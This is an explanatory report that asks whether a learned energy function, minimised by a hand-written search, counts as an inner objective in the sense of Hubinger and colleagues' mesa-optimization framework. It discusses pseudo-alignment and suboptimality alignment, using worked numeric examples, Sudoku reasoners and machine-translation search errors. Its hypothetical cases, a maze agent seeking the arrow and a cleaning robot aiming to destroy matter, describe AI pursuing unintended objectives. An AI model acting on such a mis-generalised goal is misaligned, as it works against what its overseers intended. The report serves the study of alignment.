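# Whether a learned energy function counts as an inner objective

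## What are a learned energy function and an inner objective?

In machine learning, an energy function gives each candidate answer to a problem a number, called its energy, which is lower for answers that fit the problem better. A system with an energy function can start from a guess and search for an answer with low energy, instead of computing its answer in one pass from input to output. In the systems this report covers, a neural network learns the energy function from examples, while programmers write the code for the search.

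An inner objective is the criterion a trained system uses to choose among possible outputs. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers there distinguish this criterion from the one the training process used to select the system, because the two can agree on every training example and still disagree later. They had in mind systems that learn both the criterion and the search procedure that applies it. When a learned energy function is paired with a hand-written search, only the criterion is learned, so it is unclear whether the energy function is an inner objective.

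### Prediction as a search for low energy

An energy function E(x, y) assigns an energy to each pair of an input x and a candidate output y. For a Sudoku, x would be the printed digits and y a filled-in grid. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gave the standard description of prediction and learning with such functions. Prediction means holding the observed variables fixed and looking for values of the remaining ones that minimize the energy. Learning means finding an energy function that assigns low energy to the configurations that occur in the data.

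The term "energy" comes from statistical physics, where low-energy states are more probable. An energy can define a probability in the same way, p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is a normalizing constant that adds up exp(−E) over every possible output. Z(x) is usually infeasible to compute, but prediction does not require it. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that Z(x) depends on the input and not on the candidate output, so the most probable output is the one with the lowest energy. Choosing the lowest-energy output also works for energies that define no probability distribution, provided a minimum exists.

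How a program finds a low-energy output depends on what the outputs are. With a handful of labels it can compute every energy and take the smallest. With large discrete structures it needs some form of combinatorial search. With continuous outputs and a differentiable energy, it can use gradient descent on the candidate:

y_next = y − a · dE/dy

Here dE/dy is the slope of the energy at the current candidate, and a is the step size, a positive number that scales each update. The rule moves y in the direction that decreases the energy.

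For example, the energy E = (y − 2x)² / 2 is lowest at y = 2x and has slope y − 2x. For the input x = 1, the best answer is y = 2. The candidate y starts at 0, and the step size is 0.5.

| Step | Candidate y | Slope dE/dy | Energy E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 1.875 | −0.125 | 0.008 |

Each step covers half of the remaining distance, so the candidate approaches 2 but never reaches it. The result depends on the number of steps, and a program that stops after four returns 1.875. It also depends on the step size a. With a = 1, the first step lands exactly on 2. With a = 2, the candidate jumps between 0 and 4 forever, and any larger value sends it further away at every step.

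This energy is unusually easy to minimize because it has a single minimum, given by a formula. Dai and Du give the general version, E = ‖y − f(x)‖² / (2σ²), where f is any neural network and σ is a positive constant. The energy is always lowest at y = f(x), so one evaluation of f finds the minimum. Ordinary feedforward prediction is therefore a special case of energy minimization.

Other energies have more than one valley. Consider E = (y² − x)² / 4, which is low when y is close to a square root of x. For x = 4 there are two equally deep valleys, at 2 and −2. With small steps, a search that starts at 1 ends at 2, and a search that starts at −1 ends at −2. A search that starts at exactly 0 never moves because the slope there is zero, although the energy is 4 there and 0 at both answers. Dai and Du note that with non-convex energies the search may miss the global minimum, and that the answer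 can then depend heavily on the starting point. Common remedies are to add random noise to the steps, or to run the search from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest energy.

### What training sets and what programmers write

The run above involved no learning. We can add it by replacing the 2 in the first energy with an adjustable number w, which gives E = (y − wx)² / 2. Now w is the only learned parameter, whereas a real network has millions. Programmers chose everything else, including the update rule, the step size, the starting point and the limit of four steps. They also chose the general form of E, as they choose the architecture of any network.

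Training is a second search, over w, each step of which runs the first search. Suppose w starts at 1, and the training data give 2 as the correct answer for x = 1. The four descent steps now produce 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. The training program computes how the squared difference between the final value, 0.9375, and 2 would change with w, then shifts w in the direction that reduces it. With a step size of 0.1 for this second search, one update moves w from 1 to about 1.2, and the next four descent steps end near 1.12.

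The search over candidates, called the inner loop, changes y but not w and runs every time someone uses the system. The search over parameters, called the outer loop, changes w and stops when training stops. This example sends the error back through the steps of the inner loop. That method is called unrolled training, and it is one of several ways to fit an energy.

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) builds the same two loops around a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The training algorithm draws a first candidate from random noise, takes a fixed number of descent steps on the energy, and applies a standard loss to the resulting candidate (cross-entropy for text, mean squared error for images). It backpropagates that loss through the whole descent, which requires gradients of gradients. The inference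 algorithm can run the descent from several random starts and return the candidate with the lowest energy. The number of steps, the step size and the number of starts are settings outside the network. The paper calls the energy a "verifier", meaning that the network learns to score how well a candidate fits its context. Generation then optimizes the candidate against that score.

The same energy can also be searched in more than one way. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) presents CRAM, a model whose energy provably never increases under deterministic descent in continuous time. But the paper's experiments used a form of Gibbs sampling, a randomized procedure that updates one part of the solution at a time, because randomness helped the search escape local minima and find different solutions. The order of updates depended on each cell's local energy.

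So the division of labor is clear in the code, but training can still fit the energy to the search that will use it. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, provide a good example. They vary the number of steps and the step size during training so that the energy does not come to depend on one schedule. They also add a term to the loss that encourages the descent to settle when the resulting answer is correct and to keep moving when it is wrong. The programmers wrote the descent rule, and training shaped the landscape so that this rule would succeed on it. (Their model also departs from the simple scheme in another way: the candidate is an internal state of the network, which a further learned component decodes into an answer.)

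### Energy-based models in late 2026

Dai and Du's tutorial, dated November 2026, defines an energy-based model very broadly, by three choices: the energy, the procedure that samples from it or minimizes it, and the method that fits it to data. This definition includes image-generating diffusion models, autoregressive language models and ordinary classifiers. Dai and Du acknowledge that this view explains how methods relate but does not by itself show which works better. It also does little to settle questions about inner objectives, since it covers systems that do no search when they produce an answer.

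The tutorial separately covers the narrower class of systems that minimize a learned energy over candidate solutions each time they run. IREM, an early example from 2022, solved algorithmic problems harder than those in its training data by taking more descent steps at test time. Dai and Du caution that training with a fixed number of steps does not guarantee that a longer search will improve the answer. They also describe work that learns an energy for one small constraint, such as the rule that two connected points in a graph must differ in color, and then sums many copies to solve problems on graphs larger than any in training.

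These systems are now very good at puzzles. The Energy-Based Reasoner of Chen and colleagues has 1.8 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It solves 99.4% of the 422,786 test puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark from a single start, and 99.9% when it keeps the lowest-energy result from five starts. On a benchmark of hard mazes, the corresponding figures are 87.4% and 88.3%. All of the experiments use structured algorithmic tasks, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the method scales to larger models and more general reasoning.

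The evidence on language is older and more limited. Gladstone and colleagues trained small models from scratch and compared them with a standard transformer by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their model was slightly worse on the training corpus (33.43 against 31.36) but better on three of four other datasets, including a set of school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6). It also improved up to 35% faster with scale, and they expected the advantage to hold for models a thousand times larger, which is a large extrapolation. In mid-2025 they knew of no public energy-based foundation model (a large general-purpose model). For now, the systems that most clearly have a learned energy function and a hand-written search are small and specialized, which makes them easier to study.

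### Optimizers and their objectives

The alignment half of the question starts with Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for elements that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The definition has two parts, an internal search and an explicit objective. (Energies run the other way, low for good, but searching for low E is the same as searching for high −E.)

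This definition concerns internal structure, so good results are not enough to satisfy it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs and chose that one. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of typical image classifiers, which were optimized for low error during training but generally do not optimize anything themselves. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings that do well, and a planning algorithm is also an optimizer.

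A training run can involve two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training algorithm, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to select among possible systems. If the system it produces is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that system a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is a Greek-derived coinage meant as the opposite of "meta"). Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to select among possible outputs. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that produced good performance on the training data. After training, the base objective no longer influences the system's outputs, so any difference between the two objectives will show up in behavior.

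Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including copies carried by relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out responses that evolution selected. Humans also search for ways to get what they want, and few of them want more copies of their genes in the population. A person who decides not to have children may achieve their own objectives while having low genetic fitness. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimizer, fitness is the base objective, human brains are mesa-optimizers and human aims are the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the real situation is more complicated and that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. They use it to explain the concepts and, to some extent, to prove that such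 a mismatch can exist.

They use the term pseudo-alignment for a mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective on past training data and not robustly beyond it.

A system's behavioral objective is the objective its behavior appears to optimize. More precisely, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring goals from actions, would recover. Every object has a behavioral objective in this sense, but for a brick or a bottle cap it is just "behave as this object behaves", which is uninteresting.

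The worked example shows how these objectives can differ in a very small system. The system has the energy (y − 2x)² / 2, starts at 0 and takes four steps with a step size of 0.5.

- The base objective is the squared distance between the final output and the correct answer in the training data.
- The criterion that the inner loop uses is the energy, which is lowest at 2x.
- The output is always 1.875x, because the search stops early. An observer who saw only the outputs, and assumed that the system had found its optimum, would infer that it aims at 1.875x.

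"Inner objective" covers the criterion by which a trained system selects its outputs, whether training or programmers produced the search. It is more neutral than "mesa-objective", which Hubinger and colleagues introduced for cases where training produces the optimization. It is disputed whether "mesa-objective" also covers a search that programmers wrote, so the term may not apply to the energy here.

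### Three readings of the energy

There are three main ways to understand what a learned energy is in such a system.

On the **goal reading**, the energy is something the system pursues, and the inner loop is the pursuit.

On the **heuristic reading**, the energy is a fallible estimate of how well a candidate meets some other standard. For example, a low energy for a Sudoku grid might be evidence that the grid obeys the rules.

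On the **parameterization reading**, the energy function is only a way of specifying the layers of an ordinary network, and the descent steps are those layers.

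## Must the search be learned for its objective to be an inner objective?

If a system has an inner objective only when training produced its search, then an energy minimized by ordinary gradient descent cannot be one, because that search is written by hand. In that case, it doesn't matter which of the three readings is correct.

Hubinger and colleagues defined the relevant terms, and their text supports two answers. On the narrow answer, a criterion counts as an inner objective only if training also produced the search that applies it. On the broad answer, a criterion produced by training counts if the trained system uses it to select outputs, whether or not training also produced the search.

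### Evidence for the narrow answer

For Hubinger and colleagues, mesa-optimization arises in training because it helps with the task. An energy-based model does not fit that description well, because its search does not come from training. The descent loop exists before training begins and can run on a network with random weights, although the answers will be useless.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two safety problems, one of which is unintended optimization, where a system runs a powerful search that its programmers never planned. A search that a programmer writes as a loop of gradient descent steps is not unintended in this sense.

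When discussing chess, they likewise use "mesa-optimizer" only for a network that learns to search. The best chess programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game by sampling them. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as people explicitly making an optimizer. They then consider a deep Q-network, or DQN, an ordinary network that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. They argue that if training could make a DQN good at chess, the network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, which would make it a mesa-optimizer.

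"Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests that hard-coding a search could make mesa-optimizers less likely, because a learned search would then add less. This would be an odd suggestion if the hard-coded search already made the system a mesa-optimizer.

The authors also published the paper as a series of forum posts, and one of them stated the narrow answer in the comments. A reader had argued that some of the systems discussed would contain an optimizer without being one. The author replied that the paper is about optimization inside the learned algorithm, which the system can use for any purpose, including making predictions and choosing actions. The author added that systems with hard-coded optimization are not mesa-optimizers.

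This reply gives a reason for the narrow answer. The descent loop of an energy-based model only changes y to lower E(x, y), and the network cannot call the loop for another purpose.

### Evidence for the broad answer

The definition of an optimizer requires an internal search and an explicit objective, but it doesn't specify who must have written the search. An energy-based model therefore appears to qualify, because its loop searches over outputs and its energy is a function in the code that anyone can evaluate. Gradient descent seems to count as search, since Hubinger and colleagues count training algorithms as optimizers and most of those use gradient descent.

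A footnote in the paper gives two examples of networks that optimize, and in both cases programmers built the search in. TreeQN is a reinforcement learning agent that estimates how much reward will follow each available action, partly by planning ahead with a tree search over the network's internal representation of the environment. Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer "by design". The other example, Universal Planning Networks, has gradient descent built in, which makes it more similar to energy-based models than TreeQN is.

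The footnote also suggests that training could produce similar algorithms without the programmers' help. A DQN might learn a tree search like TreeQN's, and a sufficiently flexible network might learn the gradient steps of a Universal Planning Network. If the learned program were identical to the designed one, both would be optimizers with the same objective and would give the same output for every input. But on the narrow answer, only the learned program would be a mesa-optimizer.

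Requiring the search to be learned would make "mesa-optimizer" a term about origins, like "sunburn". Two burns may look the same, but only a burn that the sun caused is a sunburn. Such terms are more useful for asking how something came about than for predicting what it will do next.

A learned energy function also fits much of the definition of a mesa-objective, since programmers do not specify it directly. They choose its general form, but in a transformer with millions of parameters, that form determines very little about which answers will have low energy. The definition applies only to mesa-optimizers, however, so whether the energy qualifies still depends on whether an energy-based model is a mesa-optimizer.

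Hubinger and colleagues come closest to discussing energy-based models in their passages on hard-coded optimization. They describe an arrangement in which the learned algorithm supplies "only the objective function and not the optimization algorithm", which is also a fair description of an energy-based model. They later suggest that hard-coding the search may let programmers specify or train the mesa-objective directly. Here they apply the term "mesa-objective" to a system with a hand-written search, which is hard to reconcile with the author's comment on the forum. The usage is inconsistent, probably because they were thinking mostly of systems that learn both the objective and the search.

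"The model" is also ambiguous. It could mean the network alone, which takes an input and a candidate answer and returns a number without searching, or the network together with the descent loop, which takes an input and searches for an answer to return. Hubinger and colleagues describe the learned algorithm as acting directly on its input, which fits the combination better because the network alone never produces an answer. Unrolled training also selects the two together, because the loss depends on the candidate at the end of the descent.

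Evan Hubinger's account in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast is compatible with both answers. He described mesa-optimization as what happens when the neural network "itself develops an optimization procedure", which means the search must be learned. But he also said search matters because, once a system searches a large space of candidates and selects among them by some criterion, "that criterion has become an objective of sorts". So much selection goes into the output, he argued, that people should want the criterion to be one they like. This reasoning applies equally to a search written by programmers.

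In the same interview, Hubinger imagined training a network on small mazes that have a green arrow at the exit, then giving it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A capable network might head for the arrow, because reaching the arrow and reaching the exit were the same thing in training. The same could happen if we replaced the network with a learned energy over routes and a hand-written search for the route with the lowest energy. Training on the small mazes could produce an energy that is lowest for routes ending at the arrow. In the larger maze, a good search would then find a route to the arrow, whether the search was learned or written by programmers.

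### The comment exchange

Readers of the forum version raised the same question. One reader asked how hard-coding the search could help, given that the risk comes from a misaligned inner objective. The reply was that it might prevent mesa-optimization entirely. In a further comment, a reader asked whether mesa-optimization requires a learned search, since they had expected that only the objective needed to be learned. They also asked whether any considerations apply only to learned search.

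Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, gave the answer, which appears on the forum page *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. Rohin Shah replied that it made sense and thanked him, so Shah had probably asked the question.

Mikulik answered only part of the question. The main benefit of hard-coding, he wrote, is that programmers get more access to the learned objective and more control over it. They could try to train it directly toward a goal they want, for example. When the search is learned too, it is harder to tell which of the network's weights represent the objective. (Whether this makes a hand-written search safer is a separate issue.)

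He did not say whether a system with a hard-coded search is a mesa-optimizer, and his wording is ambiguous. He treated mesa-optimization as something that could happen in addition to the hard-coded search, which suggests that the hard-coded search alone does not make the system a mesa-optimizer. But he also referred to the system's "learned objective" and warned that this objective could still be very wrong outside the training data.

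In later comments, Mikulik put much less weight on search. He wrote that the primary claim about mesa-optimization was that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward, however those goals are best described. He was happy to drop the idea that trained agents are well described as optimizers, which he said was never the primary claim. He wanted a term for this difference between goals and reward that implied nothing about what the goals are made of, and one of his suggestions was "inner objective gap". Shah asked why it should matter whether an agent searches internally, since the argument for risk requires only that its capabilities generalize to new situations and its objective does not.

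The broad answer loosens the definition to include any search, whether or not training produced it. Mikulik's version doesn't require a search, but it does require a goal, so it covers an energy-based model only if the system has one. On the parameterization reading, for example, the energy gives no reason to think it does.

### Steered optimizers

In 2020 Steven Byrnes argued for keeping the term "inner alignment" for what he called steered optimizers, systems in which programmers write the inner algorithm themselves.

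A steered optimizer has two layers. The inner layer learns about the world, plans and acts using a fixed algorithm that programmers wrote. The base layer monitors the inner layer as it runs and steers it with signals such as rewards. In the simplest version, the inner layer models what tends to accompany the rewards, adopts those things as goals and plans how to get more of them. The programmers know the algorithm, but by default they do not know which goals the system has at any given time.

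Byrnes thinks the human brain works more or less like this, with the neocortex as the inner layer and the subcortex as the base layer. Someone who tries a new food and finds it delicious now has the goal of eating it again. Someone else, fearing addiction, refuses to try a drug because they foresee that it would give them a new goal, and they want to protect their present ones. If a designer had built the brain to seek out the drug, this refusal would be an inner alignment failure.

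For a steered optimizer, inner alignment means that the inner layer's goals agree with the formula that computes the rewards. Byrnes used "mesa-optimizer" only for cases where training searches over algorithms and settles on one that optimizes. He therefore required the search to be learned for a mesa-optimizer, but applied "inner alignment" more widely.

In both steered optimizers and energy-based models, programmers know how the search works but haven't written down what it searches for. But a steered optimizer keeps learning while in use and can acquire new goals, whereas an ordinary energy function stays fixed once training ends.

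### Two properties in one word

The disagreement is easier to understand if we separate two properties that "mesa-optimizer" combines. The search is unplanned and the objective is unspecified, because training produced both. A system can have both properties, either one, or neither. Hubinger and colleagues had little need to separate them because the systems they mainly discuss have both.

| | Programmers specified the objective | Training produced the objective |
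|---|---|---|
| **Programmers wrote the search** | Chess program with a hand-written scoring rule | Energy-based model |
| **Training produced the search** | Learned update rule that minimizes a known loss | Mesa-optimizer in the narrow sense |

The chess program is not a mesa-optimizer on either answer. Issa Rice similarly wrote in a reply to Mikulik that if people built a machine from scratch to make as many paperclips as possible, it would have a goal, but there would be no mesa-optimizer.

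The learned update rule comes from meta-learning, in which researchers train a system to improve the parameters of other networks. The system learns how to search, but the researchers know the loss it is supposed to reduce. Hubinger and colleagues call this meta-optimization and distinguish it from the kind of learned optimization they study.

In an energy-based model, the designers specify the search but not its objective. Because they planned the search, the descent loop is not unintended optimization. The model can still have the full inner alignment problem, which comes from the unspecified objective, provided that the energy counts as an objective. The network that computes the energy could in principle also learn a search of its own. That would be mesa-optimization even in the narrow sense, and that search's objective might not be the energy.

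I would therefore answer the question in two parts.

 A system needs a learned search to be a mesa-optimizer in the narrow sense. It does not need one to have an inner objective.

### Learned reward models

But a learned objective is not automatically an inner one. A reward model, for example, is a network that learns to score outputs roughly as people would. Typically, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

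A reward model, like an energy function, is a learned function that gives each candidate a number. Yet Hubinger and colleagues count it as a base objective when they discuss a proposal by Jan Leike and colleagues to align agents through reward modeling. They also write that practitioners control the base objective either by specifying a loss function or by training a model for it.

A reward model and an energy function differ mainly in when they are used. A base objective has no influence on outputs once training is finished, so a simple test is to delete the function after training and see whether the outputs change. Deleting the reward model leaves the language model's answers the same, because the reward model has already had its effect on the weights. An energy-based model cannot answer at all without its energy function, because the descent loop has no gradient to follow.

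Training also fits the two functions to different targets. A reward model is trained on human judgments to represent what people want. If it misrepresents their wishes, the base objective differs from the programmers' intentions, which is an outer alignment problem. An energy function in unrolled training has its own base objective, such as the squared error between the final candidate and the correct answer. That loss doesn't specify a correct energy for any candidate, and it depends on the energy only through where the descent ends. If the energy and the loss favor different answers on new inputs, the mismatch has the form of an inner alignment problem.

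These differences don't always occur together. Suppose a company keeps its reward model after training. For each question, the language model writes 16 answers, and a short program returns the one with the highest score. The reward model, which learned from human judgments, has the same weights as before, but deleting it would now change the outputs. On the broad answer, it is now an inner objective because the whole system uses it to select answers, even though the search is hand-written. It was a base objective while the language model was in training.

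The paper's own usage follows this pattern in its passage on training the mesa-objective directly. Its example pairs a model that learns to predict the base objective with a powerful hard-coded search. The predictor closely resembles a reward model, but the search uses it to choose outputs, and the paper calls the system a mesa-optimizer. According to the paper, an advantage of training the predictor for accuracy is that this would favor good predictions even where a bad prediction would have led to good behavior. It cautions that the training data would still leave the predictions underdetermined in unfamiliar situations, so the method does not guarantee robust alignment.

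## How can a learned energy agree or disagree with the objective it was trained on?

The base objective and the energy cannot be compared directly because they take different inputs. The base objective takes a setting of the parameters and returns one number for how well the resulting system does on the whole training set, while the energy takes one input and one candidate answer. Learning minimizes what LeCun and colleagues call a "loss functional", which takes an entire energy function as its argument. The loss functional is usually an average over the training examples, plus a term that favors some parameter settings regardless of the data.

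### What agreement means

Comparing a learned energy with its base objective requires a function that, like the energy, depends only on the input x and a candidate output y. Most base objectives contain something close, a task loss such as squared error, which compares a single output with a single correct answer. But the correct answer is unknown when the system is in use, and some inputs have several possible answers. The usual solution is to average the task loss over the answers that might be correct, weighted by their probability given x. This average is the expected loss, and it depends only on x and y. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) takes from Bayesian decision theory the principle that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss.

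An energy agrees with the base objective on an input if its minimum is the output with the lowest expected loss. That output depends on the task loss. Suppose the correct answer to some input is 0 with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.3 and 11 with probability 0.3.

| Task loss | Answer with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 for an exact match, 1 otherwise | 0 |
| Absolute error | 10 |
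| Squared error | 6.3 |

An energy that is lowest at the most probable answer agrees with the first loss and disagrees with the other two. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) treats choosing the most probable output as the special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding in which only exact matches count. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) notes that in text generation, the most probable output is not guaranteed to be the best one for the task.

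This definition concerns only the lowest point of the energy. LeCun and colleagues note that making a decision requires only that the right answer have lower energy than every wrong one. Ranking all the answers, or accepting every answer below some threshold, also depends on the energies of the wrong answers. Two energies with the same minimum can rank the remaining candidates in opposite orders, which matters if the search stops early and returns one of them. The definition also applies to one input at a time, so an energy can agree with the objective on every training input and disagree elsewhere.

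### What each training method makes the energy measure

Maximum likelihood training makes the correct answers in the data as probable as possible under p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x). The loss for one example is E(x, y) + log Z(x). Reducing it lowers the energy of the correct answer and raises the energies of other answers that the model considers probable. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model's probabilities match the true ones. Taking logarithms then gives

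E(x, y) = −log p(y | x) − log Z(x)

For a single input, an energy difference of 1 means that the lower-energy answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. But Z(x) may differ for each input, so energies for different inputs are not comparable. A grid with energy 3 may be a better answer to its Sudoku than a grid with energy 1 is to a different Sudoku. In the example with three possible answers, this energy is lowest at 0, even if the programmers care about squared error.

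Contrastive training avoids computing Z(x). In the ranking version of noise contrastive estimation, the network must pick the correct answer from a set that also contains several wrong answers drawn from a known noise distribution. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, proved that the optimum gives the correct conditional probabilities, again with a free constant for each input. In the binary version, the network classifies each candidate separately as real or noise. Ma and Collins showed that this version requires the stronger assumption that Z(x) is the same for every input.

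The ranking method has to correct for how often the noise distribution produces each candidate. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (Singh, Tu and Sindhwani, 2023) studies a method that trains robots from demonstrations without this correction, and proves that the resulting energy measures the ratio p(y | x) / p_noise(y | x). Candidates that the noise rarely produces therefore get energies that are too low. For example, suppose the correct answers follow a bell curve centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise follows one centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The energy should be lowest at 1, but without the correction it is lowest at 4/3, and more data does not fix this. Uniform noise removes the bias, but in high dimensions it produces wrong answers that are so easy to spot that training stalls.

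This is an outer alignment problem. Training found the energy that the contrastive loss rewards, but that loss, the base objective, was wrong for the task.

Score matching adjusts the network until the slope of the energy, dE/dy, matches the slope of −log p(y | x). It does not fit the energy's height. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Model for Regression* (2020) points out that these slopes do not depend on Z(x), so the method never has to compute it. But the difference in height between two valleys depends on all the slopes between them, and Dai and Du note that the learned slopes are inaccurate where data are scarce. If the correct answers cluster around −2 and 2, the energy may have valleys in the right places while the less probable one is deeper. This would not affect a single gradient descent, which uses only slopes. A program that ran several descents and kept the lowest-energy result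 could consistently choose the less probable answer.

Another approach ties the energy to the task loss instead of to probability. Gygli, Norouzi and Angelova (2017), in *Deep Value Networks Learn to Evaluate and Iteratively Refine Structured Outputs*, trained a network to predict how well a candidate outline of a horse in a photograph overlaps the correct outline (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). Training uses the correct outline to compute each candidate's true overlap and penalizes the network for predicting too high or too low. After training, gradient ascent starts from a blank outline and changes it to increase the predicted overlap, usually converging within 30 steps.

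The negative of this score is an energy. If several answers are possible, the best prediction of the score is its average, so at the training optimum the energy equals the expected loss plus a constant. In the example above, an energy trained this way on squared error would be lowest at 6.3. Gygli and colleagues contrast their method with margin training, which only requires the correct answer to outscore each wrong answer by a sufficient amount and doesn't otherwise constrain the scores.

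All of these methods evaluate the energy or its slopes directly during training, often at candidates that the search would never return. Hubinger and colleagues mainly discuss a different situation, in which training evaluates a system's outputs and can influence its objective only indirectly.

Unrolled training is closer to their situation because it scores only the final output. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2017) describes this as choosing a specific descent algorithm and optimizing its performance, instead of reasoning about the energy's exact minimum. The energy then doesn't have to measure anything in particular.

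A perfect training loss does not guarantee that the energy agrees with the base objective, even on the training data. In the small system with energy (y − wx)² / 2, the four descent steps end at 0.9375wx, so training must set w to about 2.13 for the system to output 2x. The training loss is then zero and every output is correct, but the minimum of the energy is at about 2.13x, which is wrong for every input except 0. Running the search for longer would make the answers worse. Larger systems have similar problems. *NOVAS* (2020) describes an energy that gave a very low loss without reflecting the true relationship, and Sodhi, Dexheimer and colleagues (2021) warn in *LEO* that the learned function can depend on the number of steps.

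### An energy that agrees only on the training data

Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the correct answer is always 2x. Two energies that fit these data perfectly are

A: (y − 2x)² / 2

B: (y − 2x − x(x − 1)(x − 2))² / 2

The extra term in B is zero when x is 0, 1 or 2. On those inputs the two energies are identical for every candidate, including the wrong ones, so even a method that checks every candidate could not use the data to tell them apart. On other inputs they have different minima.

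| Input x | Minimum of A | Minimum of B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |

If the true rule is 2x everywhere, B is pseudo-aligned, meaning it agrees with the base objective on the training data but not beyond it. However, the training loss averages over three examples and doesn't cover x = 3. Calling B wrong there requires extending the objective to new inputs, where the squared error depends on the true rule. If that rule included the extra term, A would be the pseudo-aligned energy. A preference for simpler formulas would favor A, but that preference comes from the programmers, not from the three examples.

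The search works equally well on both energies because at x = 3 they are parabolas of the same width. Starting from 0, ten steps of size 0.5 bring the candidate within 0.01 of A's minimum and 0.02 of B's. Both final energies are almost zero, so the final energy can't be used to detect that 12 is the wrong answer.

### Failures of search and failures of the objective

A system of this kind can give a wrong answer for two reasons. In a search failure, a candidate with lower energy exists and the search misses it. In an objective failure, the lowest-energy candidate is not the best answer. Machine translation researchers distinguish search errors from model errors in the same way, as the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains.

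If the correct answer is known, comparing its energy with that of the returned answer helps to show whether an error comes from the search or from the learned energy. Suppose the correct answer at x = 3 is 6 and the search stops after four steps. With A, the search returns 5.625, which has an energy of 0.07, while the correct answer has an energy of 0, so the search missed a better candidate. With B, it returns 11.25, which has an energy of 0.28, while the correct answer has an energy of 18, so the error comes from the learned energy. The search also stopped short of B's minimum, but reaching it would have increased the error.

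A search failure can also hide an objective failure. The descent on B visits 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25, so a program that stopped after one step would give exactly the right answer at x = 3. (It would get the training inputs 1 and 2 wrong, so nobody would choose that setting for this system.)

This happened with machine translation. A translation model gives each possible translation a probability, and its negative logarithm serves as an energy. The usual hand-written search, beam search, builds translations word by word and keeps only a few of the most probable partial ones. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, compared it with an exact search they wrote. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so the exact search could safely discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

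They tested both searches on 2,169 English sentences, using the same model to translate them into German. Beam search with ten partial translations failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, but it scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Exact search always found the most probable translation and scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was empty.

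The translation system, which behaved well until it got a better search, resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves well because of some defect in its optimization. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans well until it learns more about the world.

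The empty translations could occur even if training had fitted the probabilities perfectly. Suppose one training sentence in a thousand has a blank translation by mistake, and a long sentence has millions of acceptable translations, each with a probability far below one in a thousand. The blank could then be the most probable output, although almost any reader would prefer one of the acceptable translations. Stahlberg and Byrne mention noisy training data as one of several proposed causes. They also found that dividing each score by the length of the translation removed the bias toward short outputs. On a subset of the sentences, exact search then scored 36.4, below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search scored.

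Some models do not have this problem. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce inflected forms of words, such as plurals. The empty string was almost never the most probable output, and greedy search often found the optimum. This fits the explanation above, since a word usually has only one or two correct forms, so the probability is not spread over millions.

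In the Sudoku system of Chen and colleagues, many of the remaining errors appear to be search failures. Descent sometimes settled in a local minimum at a wrong solution, but runs that solved a puzzle tended to end at lower energy than runs that did not. When several runs attempted the same puzzle, choosing the one with the lowest energy was almost as accurate as choosing with access to the correct solution. The correct solution therefore usually had lower energy than the wrong ones that the search found. This evidence covers only puzzles like those in training, so it does not show how the energy would rank solutions to a different kind of puzzle.

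### Is an objective failure just a generalization error?

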